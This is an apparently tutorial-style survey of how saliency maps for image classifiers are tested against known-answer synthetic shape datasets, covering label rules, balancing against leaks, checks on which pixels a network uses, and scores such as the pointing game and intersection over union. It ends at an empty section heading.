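# Testing saliency maps on synthetic shape tasks with the pointing game, intersection over union and concentration scores

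## What a saliency map claims, and why testing it needs a known answer

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each possible label. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array with one number per pixel, where each number represents how much that pixel mattered to one of the scores. An attribution method computes the map from a classifier and an image. People use these maps to check whether a network gets its answers for a good reason, for instance whether a network that reads medical scans responds to the disease or to an unrelated feature of the image.

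Take a classifier small enough to read. Its images have four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its score for some label is

S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₄

The third pixel has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the score. On the image (1, 1, 1, 0) the score is 1. One reasonable saliency map lists the sizes of the weights, (2, 1, 0, 4), because these give the change in the score when a pixel changes a little. Another multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, which gives (2, −1, 0, 0), and these numbers add up to the score. The fourth pixel ranks first in one map and gets zero in the other. Both maps are valid because they measure different things. But both give the third pixel zero, and any map that didn't would be wrong, whatever it was meant to measure.

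A real network has no such weights to read off. Even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels gives it 4,096 inputs, and the score depends on them through many layers of non-linear steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that the problem is underdetermined, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a single prediction among thousands of pixels of unknown importance. Every method has to add its own assumptions to pick one map.

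### How the methods compute a map

The oldest method in common use extends the first of the two maps above to networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the network near the given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel's value in the map is the size of its derivative (for a colour image, the largest across the three channels). These gradient maps tend to look speckled. To reduce this, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than about 50 copies makes little visible difference.

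Input times gradient is the second map above, with derivatives in place of weights. It shares a weakness with the plain gradient, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-pixel network whose score climbs from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a pixel value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel did all the work. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image x:

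aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the one-pixel network this comes to 1, the full change in the score. In general the values add up to the difference between the score on the image and the score on the baseline, a property called completeness. A pixel that equals the baseline gets zero however the network uses it, because the factor in front is then zero. With a black baseline, the map can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white ground, and a black background always gets zero.

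Guided backpropagation and its predecessor, the deconvolutional network, change the backward pass at rectifiers, the units that replace negative values with zero. An ordinary gradient passes back through a rectifier only where the unit's input was positive. The deconvolutional network instead passes back only positive signals, and guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Wang and colleagues note that neither method can identify pixels that count against the label.

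Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. In its basic form, each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, and the total stays the same at every layer. DeepLIFT similarly distributes a difference in scores. It runs the network on a reference image as well, and divides the change in the score according to how far each unit has moved from its reference value. These methods overlap with gradient methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one common LRP rule reduces to input times gradient in a rectifier network without bias terms.

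Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer rather than on pixels. Each map is a coarse grid of how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is blurry because it must be stretched to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights differently, while Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score, instead of gradients, to set that map's weight.

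Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of the image and observed the classifier's output in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME hides many random combinations of parts, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses the model's coefficients as the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the image. Computing it exactly requires running the network on every subset of features, which is infeasible for pixels, so in practice SHAP relies on one of several approximations, such as DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

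### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input are more relevant than others to the model's decision. The claim is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects the model to use. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation leaves the judge worse off than no explanation.

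*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives a clear example for images. A network can learn to label a photograph "baseball bat" by recognising the hitter and the glove, without using the bat itself. A faithful saliency map for that network would highlight the hitter and the glove and leave the bat dark. Most people would think this map was wrong, because they would expect the network to have used the bat.

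Now let an evaluator draw a box around the bat and give high marks to maps that fall inside it.

| The network uses | The map highlights | Mark against the box | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bat | the bat | high | yes |
| the bat | the hitter and the glove | low | no |
| the hitter and the glove | the hitter and the glove | low | yes |
| the hitter and the glove | the bat | high | no |

The marks in the lower half of the table are backwards. The evaluator can't tell which half applies, because both networks label the photograph correctly. High accuracy on a test set doesn't distinguish the networks either if the test photographs contain the same hitters and gloves. A low mark may therefore mean a bad map or a network that relies on unexpected cues, and a high mark may mean a good map or errors in the map and the network that cancel out. This ambiguity is a bigger problem because people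 compute attribution maps largely to catch networks that rely on unexpected cues.

Researchers acknowledged this problem in early papers. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on which integrated gradients marks pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. A box around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, yet the network may well use it. They report that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of the model from those of the method and from artefacts of altering the image. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle they set out to remove might accurately reflect what the network does. Without a ground truth, they compared maps by eye, and one of their two criteria, that the highlights should lie on the object and not on the background, tests plausibility. They also judged by eye that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest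 maps, though it was prone to failure on some images. According to Sarpong and Commey, Adebayo and colleagues later found that these maps look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

A box around the object is a good standard for judging a map when the aim is to find the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in a localisation contest, using a network trained without boxes, and got 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%. Even for this task, they used colour to extend the highlighted area to the whole object, because the map might cover only the part most useful for recognising it. If a network recognises a bat by its handle, a faithful map will highlight the handle and miss most of the bat.

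The usual way to test faithfulness without a mask is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure the drop in the score. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training set, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned to axioms, conditions such as completeness that any good method should meet. These rule out some methods but still leave more than one. For example, suppose the score is the smaller of two pixel values, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first pixel, the Shapley value gives half to each, and Sundararajan and colleagues grant that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, where the same distinction applies, still calls faithfulness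 an open validation problem.

### What a known answer has to be

We can solve this problem if we know beforehand which pixels the network uses. Synthetic shape tasks aim to provide that knowledge. The evaluator draws the images and writes the rule that labels them, and so decides which shapes carry the information. Kim and colleagues do this with letters and boxes on a black background, a simplified version of the bat, the hitter and the glove.

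Jacovi and Goldberg object that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-made gold labels. They argue that a person who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model, and that labels reflect a person's idea of what the model ought to do. A mask drawn from a label rule is also human-made. If the evaluator merely assumes that the network follows the rule, the objection applies, and the shape task has the same problem as the box around the bat, only with simpler pictures. The objection no longer applies once the evaluator has confirmed that the trained network responds to the intended shapes and to nothing else, because the mask then describes this network rather than a person's expectations.

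A correct mask can test only part of what a saliency map claims. It shows which pixels are relevant but not how much credit each should get, so it cannot determine whether the credit in the two-pixel example should be split 1 and 0 or half and half. It can expose attribution to pixels that the network ignores, like the third pixel of the four-pixel classifier. Avoiding such attribution is a modest requirement, but not every method guarantees it by design. Sarpong and Commey note that under certain rules LRP can assign relevance to an input that does not affect the output.

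An attribution prior is an expectation about where attribution should fall, fixed before anyone computes a map. In work on training, the term also means a penalty that pushes a network's attribution towards a chosen region. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train networks this way in *Where Not to Learn*, using boxes that they call human priors and treat as weak, possibly incomplete guidance rather than causal ground truth. Such a penalty changes the network, while an expectation is used only to judge the map. From here on, this report uses the term only in the first sense.

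### Notation and the three scores

Here a is an attribution map and aᵢ is its value at pixel i. M is the ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the evaluator takes to be relevant to the classifier's output on that image. The area fraction f is the fraction of the image's pixels that are in M. Any score has to be compared with what a map of random numbers would score. For example, a 10 by 10 pixel box in a 64 by 64 image has f = 100/4,096, or about 0.024, so a random map would have its highest pixel inside the box on roughly one image in 41. For a 4 by 4 box, it would be one in 256.

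Three scores compare a with M. The pointing game is the share of images on which the map's highest pixel falls inside the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the map's highest pixels and divides the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover. Concentration is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the mask. Names vary between papers. Kim and colleagues, for example, call concentration the "attribution focus level" and use "pointing game" for any comparison of a map with an expected region, including IoU.

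## Drawing the images and writing the label rule

All three scores require the mask M. In a shape task, the program that draws the images provides the mask by recording where it puts each object. The evaluator chooses the objects, places them at random, writes a rule that assigns each image a label based on its objects, balances everything the rule doesn't mention, and trains a network on the result. The balancing needs the most care because training pushes a network to use anything that predicts the label, including features the evaluator didn't think of.

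### Twelve kinds of image and seven rules

Kim and colleagues built a family of tasks called TextBox. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has a black background with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter corresponds to the baseball bat of the earlier example, the large box to the glove and the small box to the hitter. Other shapes or colours would work as well.

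The letter has three settings (none, A or B) and each box has two (absent or present), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues generate images separately for each combination and call each set a bucket. Images in the same bucket differ only in where the objects lie. Because the locations are random, a network can't learn that an object in a particular corner means label 1. The program also keeps the objects from overlapping, so every white pixel belongs to exactly one object.

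A rule then assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each bucket. Kim and colleagues wrote seven rules and trained a separate network on each.

| Name | Label rule | Combinations without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | none |
| Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B | no letter |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | none |
| Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B | neither small box nor letter |
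| Complex-CR2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B | neither large box nor letter |
| Complex-CR3 | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | small box but no letter |
| Complex-CR4 | With the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | large box but no letter |

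The abbreviations describe how far the network should rely on the boxes. NR means no reliance, FR means full reliance and CR means conditional reliance. Kim and colleagues leave out any bucket whose images lack a letter that the rule needs, because those images have no label. Simple-NR therefore uses eight buckets and each conditional rule uses ten.

In earlier controlled tests, only one region of the image was relevant, usually the object or the background. Kim and colleagues added rules with several relevant objects because a network that reads medical scans or steers a car may have to combine regions. The conditional rules are the most demanding because an object's role changes from image to image. Under Complex-CR1, the large box determines the label when the small box is present and is a distractor when the small box is absent, so a method that highlights the large box in every image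 will be right on only some of them.

### The rule "both boxes present"

Complex-FR shows how a rule leads to a mask. The label is 1 if the image contains both boxes, and the letter never matters.

| Bucket | Letter | Boxes | Label | Focus on | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | A | none | 0 | – | A |
| 3 | B | none | 0 | – | B |
| 4 | none | small | 0 | – | – |
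| 5 | A | small | 0 | – | A |
| 6 | B | small | 0 | – | B |
| 7 | none | large | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | A | large | 0 | – | A |
| 9 | B | large | 0 | – | B |
| 10 | none | both | 1 | both boxes | – |
| 11 | A | both | 1 | both boxes | A |
| 12 | B | both | 1 | both boxes | B |

The table in the paper omits buckets 8 and 9 from the list of letters to avoid. Kim and colleagues include them on their poster for the same work, as the rule requires.

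A box that appears alone, as in buckets 4 to 9, doesn't count as an object to focus on or to avoid. In bucket 7 the label is 0 because the small box is missing. That box could have been anywhere on the black background, so there are no particular pixels for a map to highlight. The large box doesn't determine the label, since removing it would leave the label at 0. Kim and colleagues compute no score for an object that is absent from the image, so only buckets 10 to 12 test whether a map highlights the relevant objects. The other buckets can only test whether it avoids highlighting the letter.

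The rule also assigns nine buckets to label 0 and three to label 1. If all buckets were the same size, a network that always predicted 0 would be right 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore train on 2,000 images from each of the nine buckets and 6,000 from each of the three, which gives 18,000 images per label.

The extra images have to come equally from all three buckets, 6,000 from each, so that each letter setting is equally common under both labels and the letter does not help predict the label. If the evaluator instead took 14,000 images from bucket 12 and 2,000 each from buckets 10 and 11, the labels would still be evenly split, but the letter B would appear in 78% of the images with label 1 and 33% of those with label 0. An image with a B would then have label 1 in 70% of cases, so a network could improve its accuracy by using the letter, which the mask excludes.

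Even on a balanced set, a network can score well by following only half of the rule. A network that outputs 1 whenever it detects the large box is right on 30,000 of the 36,000 training images, or 83%. All its errors fall in buckets 7 to 9, so the evaluator will see them only by checking each bucket separately.

For the conditional rules, balance has to hold within each case of the rule. Under Complex-CR1, when the small box is absent, the large box appears equally often beside A (label 0) and beside B (label 1). But the large box alone gives the right label in eight of the ten buckets, so a network can reach 80% accuracy without learning the condition. For each of the four conditional rules, Kim and colleagues use 15,000 training images per bucket, or 150,000 per rule. They also use a larger network than for the simple rules, because smaller ones didn't reach near-perfect accuracy.

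### One shape on a crowded background

A black background contains nothing that could compete with the objects. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) instead used crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They needed images with a known answer to find out which mask-free scores can be trusted. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, over one of these scenes, and the label is one of the six combinations of shape and fill. The ground-truth mask is the shape's own pixels.

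Colour, rotation, scale and position are random, and each removes a shortcut. If every class had its own colour, a single pixel of the shape would reveal the label. If the shapes were always upright, a long vertical edge would suggest a square, and a network could identify it from a short piece of one side. With random rotation, the same edge could belong to a triangle. Random scale keeps the number of coloured pixels from identifying the class, as it would if all filled squares were the same size. It also produces some very small shapes, which Domeniconi and colleagues wanted because a blurry map can't mark them precisely. Random position means that a network has to locate the shape, and a map that always highlights the centre has no advantage.

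The background scenes for all six classes come from the same distribution, so no scene is more likely to appear with a circle than with a square. Photographs don't have this property. Domeniconi and colleagues describe, for example, a bird species that appears only in front of trees. An outline of that bird has the same flaw as the box around the bat.

The other precaution is to use different scenes in the training set and the test set. In a finite training set, one scene may by chance appear mostly with triangles, and a network could memorise that pairing. This would help it in training but not on new scenes. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on the test set, so they can't have depended much on memorised scenes.

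Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that any attribution to the background is an error, but equal distributions don't quite establish this. Although they ensure that the background carries no information about the class, a network may still need the background to detect an object's outline, which is a difference between object pixels and background pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes, and they propose adding more kinds of object and occlusions, where one object partly hides another.

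### Marking the part that distinguishes a class

A mask of the whole object treats all its pixels alike, although often only part of the object distinguishes one class from another. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generate a ground-truth map with graded values along with each image. Nine of their ten classes show simple cells: three kinds of round cell (plain, with a bar, or with a plus sign), three rectangular cells with different border colours, and three round cells with one, three or eight tails. The tenth class has no cell. There are three types of background, one of them plain and dark.

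The program draws each cell part by part and assigns each part a value as it goes. Background pixels get 0, pixels that only show where the cell is get 0.4, and pixels of a distinguishing feature get 0.9. For a rectangular cell, the feature is the coloured border. Nobody has to label pixels by hand, and the evaluator can see whether a saliency map highlights the feature or only the cell.

Tjoa and Guan admit that the values still depend on judgement. In a plain round cell, the program gives 0.9 to the border and 0.4 to the interior. But a plain cell lacks the bar that crosses a barred cell's interior, so a network might well use the interior to tell the two apart.

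### Changing the relevant object without changing the image

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, change which object is relevant by asking a different question about the same image, whereas the tasks so far usually use a different image. Their dataset builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with questions about them. The network receives an image and a question and picks one of 28 answers. Each scene has 3 to 10 solid objects placed at random on a grey plane. The objects come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes.

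A simple question asks for one property of one object, such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere. The mask covers that sphere, and every other object is a distractor. A question about another object in the same scene has a different mask, so a map that highlights whatever stands out in the image can't match both masks. To get exact masks, Arras and colleagues render each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for each object. There are 10,000 scenes and 39,761 simple questions.

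Another 100,000 questions are complex, and for these even a fully known rule doesn't determine a single mask. For example, a question may ask how many objects are left of the grey cube. CLEVR stores each question as a small program, which here finds the grey cube, collects the objects to its left and counts them. The narrowest mask contains only the cube, which the question singles out. A wider mask adds the objects that the program counts. A still wider one adds every object that the program selects along the way, such as all grey objects if it filters by colour before shape. Arras and colleagues supply all three masks, plus one of every object in the scene. The simple questions test a method better, because a low score on a complex question may only mean that the network solves it in a different order from the stored program.

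Some objects stand close together or partly hide each other. This stops a network from recognising a shape by the empty space around it, which would be evidence outside the mask. The shadow that a lit object casts on the plane is harder to exclude, and its outline can indicate the shape even though the mask leaves it out. A uniform plane is therefore slightly more informative than Arras and colleagues assume.

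### Linear and non-linear rules, and noise that helps the network

TextBox varies the number of relevant objects. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, instead vary the kind of calculation that the rule requires. Their 64 by 64 images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. Both have the same number of pixels (256 in most of the tasks), so the total area doesn't reveal the class. Both also look different in each of their four orientations. In the basic version the image is a weighted sum of a shape a and a background η,

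x = αa + (1 − α)η

where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. There are four rules:

- In the linear task, class 0 has a T near the top left corner and class 1 has an L near the bottom right. A weighted sum of the pixels can separate the classes.
- The multiplicative task has the same shapes in the same places, but each image is (1 − αa)η. The shape now changes how strongly the background varies under it. Random noise is as often negative as positive, so the average of every pixel stays at zero in both classes, and a weighted sum no longer separates them.
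- The task with moved and rotated shapes puts a T or an L anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. The blocks are smaller here, to leave room for more positions.
- In the XOR task ("exclusive or"), every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class is 0 if both have the same sign and 1 if the signs differ. Neither shape says anything about the class without the other. A weighted sum can get at most three of the four sign combinations right, or 75%, which is below the 80% accuracy that Clark and colleagues require before they count a task as learned.

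Shapes in the linear task have fixed positions, so if the top left corner is empty, the image must belong to class 1. The empty corner is therefore as informative as the L at the other end, and Clark and colleagues include both places in the mask of every image in the linear and multiplicative tasks. In TextBox, the boxes have no fixed positions, so no particular empty spot shows that one is missing.

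They also use three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and grey photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share much of their noise, so a network can use a pixel just outside the shape to estimate the background brightness there and subtract it from the pixels inside the shape. The outside pixel is then a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label on its own but helps to cancel noise in other inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are 1 and −1, even though x₂ contains only the disturbance.

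Whether x₂ belongs in the mask depends on what the map is meant to show. Clark and colleagues leave suppressors out because they count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or tied to it by construction. This makes sense if the map is meant to show which parts of the image depend on the class. But the network also uses x₂. If s = 3 and d = 2, the output is 3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it to 5. A faithful map must therefore give x₂ some importance, but x₂ is outside the mask, so XAI-TRIS can give faithful maps lower scores when the noise is smoothed. Independent noise avoids this problem because pixels outside the shape don't help the network. The problem remains in photographs and crowded picture-book scenes, where neighbouring pixels also resemble each other.

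### Leaks

A leak is a property of the images that isn't part of the label rule but still predicts the label. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to detect the cross. The evaluator can prevent this in a generated dataset if someone anticipates the leak.

| Property that goes with the label | What the network can use | How to balance it |
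|---|---|---|
| Position, such as circles always on the left | brightness at one spot, even when the spot is empty | the same range of random positions for every class |
| Colour, such as red squares and blue circles | any single pixel of the shape | a random colour for each shape, from the same palette |
| Size, such as squares that cover more pixels than circles | the total area | the same spread of areas for every class |
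| Background, such as one scene that appears mostly with triangles | the scene | one pool of scenes for all classes, and new scenes in the test set |
| A distractor that is more common with one label | the distractor | equal shares of it under every label |

Some of these leaks do more harm than others. A leak through the background or a distractor leads the network to use pixels outside the mask, so faithful maps score worse than unfaithful ones, as happened with the bat. When colour or size correlates with the label, the evidence is still on the shape, so the mask as a whole remains right. But the network may need only a small part of the shape, and a faithful map could then cover just one corner of a square.

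Size is hard to balance fully because a square and a circle cannot match in both width and area. A square 20 pixels wide covers 400 pixels, while a circle of the same width covers about 314. To cover 400, the circle has to be about 22.6 pixels wide. Random scaling makes the ranges of area and width overlap, which weakens both cues.

Whenever a rule depends on whether an object is present, brightness can differ with the label, which gives a network a shortcut. In TextBox, an image with both boxes and no letter has 116 white pixels, and no image with fewer boxes and no letter has more than 100. A network could use the total amount of white, but it would then have to account for the letter's pixels, although the rule ignores the letter. One remedy is to replace an absent object with another of equal area, for example the 10 by 10 box with a 5 by 20 bar, so that both kinds of image have the same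 amount of white. The replacement also gives saliency maps something to highlight in label-0 images, since the bar shows that the box is missing. The moved and rotated tetrominoes of XAI-TRIS already work this way, with an L wherever there is no T.

A leak can also arise after the images are drawn. Programs often subtract each image's average brightness before training. On a black image, this changes the background from 0 to −0.024 if only the large box is present and to −0.028 if both boxes are. The difference is small, but it appears in every background pixel and correlates with the label. Subtracting the same fixed number from every image avoids this.

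Balancing each property separately isn't enough. Suppose that half the shapes in each class are red and half are blue, and that half are on the left and half on the right. Colour and position both look balanced. But if class 0 has only red shapes on the left and blue ones on the right, while class 1 has the reverse, the two properties together give the label exactly. This is the XOR rule of Clark and colleagues, produced by accident. If Z stands for everything that the rule doesn't mention, taken together, the condition is

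P(Z | label 0) = P(Z | label 1)

The simplest way to meet this requirement is to draw all of Z from one random process that doesn't use the label. This balances the classes only on average, so a small dataset can still be unbalanced by chance. With 200 images per label, the share that contains a given distractor will typically be off by 3 or 4 percentage points, while with 18,000 it will typically be off by less than half a point. Kim and colleagues fix the number of images per bucket, which removes this error for which objects are present but not for where they are.

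An evaluator can test for leaks outside the mask before computing any map. They redraw every image without the relevant objects, leave everything else unchanged, and train a network to predict the original labels from these images. If there are two equally common labels, its accuracy on new images should stay near 50%. The objects have to be left out of the drawing rather than painted over, because a painted patch can keep the outline of the shape, and the network will use that to predict the label.

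## Checking which pixels the trained network uses

If the images pass this last test, so that no network can beat guessing once the relevant objects are gone, then a network that labels 99% of the complete images correctly must be using those objects. But it may be using only one of them, or a small piece of one. The label rule determines which pixels are enough to work out the label. Often several different sets of pixels are enough, and the trained network may use any of them.

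In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how a network might tell squares from circles. It could respond to the whole square, to the straight edges or only to the corners. All three give perfect accuracy, but a mask of the whole square is correct only for the first. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases like this, where many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

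Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with a network trained on two classes of one image each. One image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image were designed to be relevant, and the network reached 100% accuracy. They then split each image into one with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly but gave the two centre images the same label. A mask based on the design would have included the centre objects, so a faithful map would have scored lower for not highlighting them.

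They conclude that the network ignored the centre completely. Four test images can't quite show that, because a weak response to the centre that never changed the label would give the same results. The design also made the failure likely, because the edge objects were in different corners and the network could rely on position alone. Random positions would have removed that shortcut. The experiment proves that a network can have perfect accuracy when the mask is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with thousands of balanced images.

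### Accuracy on every kind of image

The easiest check is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of objects, using TextBox's buckets. Under the rule "both boxes present", images with only the large box differ from images with both boxes only in the small box, so a network that labels both kinds correctly must respond to the small box. Likewise, if it correctly labels images with only the small box and images with both, it must respond to the large box. If accuracy is equally high with an A, with a B and with no letter, the letter doesn't determine any labels.

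The letter may still change the score without changing the label. For example, a network could output 0.99 without a letter and 0.90 with one, and both count as label 1. The evaluator can check for this by having the program draw the image with and without the letter, keeping every other object in the same place, and comparing the two scores.

Even matched pairs only test whole objects, so they can miss a network's dependence on part of an object, as the amount-of-white shortcut from the previous section shows. Suppose every letter has 30 white pixels. A network could count the white pixels, subtract 30 if it recognises a letter, and answer 1 if more than 108 remain. It would be right on all twelve buckets, and removing the letter would never change the final count. But if half of the letter were erased from an image that also contains the large box, and the network no longer recognised the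 letter, the final count would rise from 100 to 115 and its answer would change from 0 to 1. The network therefore uses the letter's pixels, even though removing the whole letter has no effect. A saliency map that highlighted those pixels would be faithful, but the mask would treat it as wrong.

### Taking parts away

A more direct approach is to remove part of the object and measure how far the score drops. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built a dataset for this purpose. Each computer-rendered bird has five removable parts, chosen from 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail. These make 2,592 possible birds, of which they drew 50 at random to serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

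To avoid unfamiliar holes in the image, Hesse and colleagues render the scene again without the part, so that whatever was behind it comes into view. They also include birds with missing parts in the training set. Such a bird may fit several species, so its training label gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the importance of part j as

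gⱼ = S(x) − S(x without part j)

where S is the network's score for the class. If the score for a species is 8 with the tail and 3 without it, the tail's importance is 5. This number describes the network and not the label rule, so it holds even when the network is wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rely on this when they extend the method to black and white silhouettes. Without colour some species look identical, which leaves 47 of the 50, and their network performs less well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89). They argue that this doesn't matter, because the importance of each part comes from the network's own output. A check based on accuracy has nothing to offer for a network like that.

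The formula removes one part at a time, so it can miss parts that the network uses. Suppose the network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, whichever it finds. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get zero even though the network uses only those two parts. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise the same objection to tests that delete pixels. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. With only five parts, an evaluator can avoid this problem by rendering a bird with all 32 combinations of parts and computing exact Shapley values, which would give the beak and the tail half the credit each.

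Redundancy is common in this dataset because so few of the possible birds exist. The beak and tail may be enough to identify a species, and so may the wings and feet. For one of their scores, Hesse and colleagues therefore list every sufficient set of parts and compare the map with the set that fits it best, so a faithful map doesn't lose points for leaving out parts the network didn't need. However, a map can also get a full score for highlighting the beak and tail when the network used the wings and feet.

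Part removal doesn't show which pixels within a part the network uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assign the part's importance to each of its pixels, whether the network uses the whole beak or just its tip. This also gives large parts more weight. If a 400-pixel wing and a 20-pixel eye are equally important, the wing accounts for 95% of the total in the ground-truth map. The silhouettes have another problem, because removed pixels become background. Removing a part that lies in front of the body therefore leaves a hole shaped like that part, where the colour version would show the body.

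### Making high accuracy depend on one feature

Zhou and colleagues modify photographs so that a network can only do well by using a feature they inserted. Their motivating example resembles the X-rays with the small cross. The images from a cancer centre carry a timestamp, and a network may use either the timestamp or genuine medical signs.

One way to check which pixels a network uses starts with reassigning the labels in a two-label dataset. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label. A network that relies on the original content of the photographs can then expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. The next step is to insert a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image with label 1. Any network that clearly exceeds the accuracy limit must be using the watermark.

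At r = 0.5, the original image content does not help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this setting on pairs of easily confused bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise or a change of brightness or hue as the inserted feature. About 70 of them reached more than 95% accuracy. On 200 test images, the probability of reaching that accuracy by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰. At r = 0.8, a network with perfect accuracy must use the watermark but may also use the bird. If Shapley values are used to divide the credit for accuracy, the inserted feature gets at least 1.5 − r, here 70%, and the remaining 30% could go to either feature.

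Earlier datasets did not reassign the labels. Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and expected all attribution to fall on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Since the network could use either to determine the label, a map that correctly highlighted the animal would have received a lower score.

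A balanced shape task meets the same condition without relabelling, because everything except the relevant objects is already uninformative. In both cases, the argument proves only that the network uses something inside the region that the inserted feature changes. It doesn't show, for example, whether the network uses the whole watermark or one stroke of one letter.

### Cutting the connections

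An experimenter can guarantee that some pixels have no influence. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and compute a saliency map for the class in one cell. In an ordinary network, though, every cell can influence every score. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, one dog's fur may well raise the score for the other's breed, so attribution in the wrong cell isn't necessarily an error.

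Rao and colleagues' DiFull setting removes this possibility. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classifier, which is equivalent to setting every connection that crosses a cell border to zero. A pixel in one cell therefore cannot influence another cell's score, regardless of accuracy, balance or what the network learned. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. If a map for the top left cell highlights the bottom right cell, it has marked pixels that look like the class but that the top left classifier never received.

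The guarantee only rules out pixels outside the right cell. Inside that cell, the network may use the object, the background or one corner. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting that doesn't occur in typical networks. Their compromise, DiPart, processes the whole grid in the usual way and separates only the last step, so pixels near a border can still affect the neighbouring cell. The same design would suit a shape task, with the relevant shape in one cell and a distractor in another.

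### Setting the weights by hand

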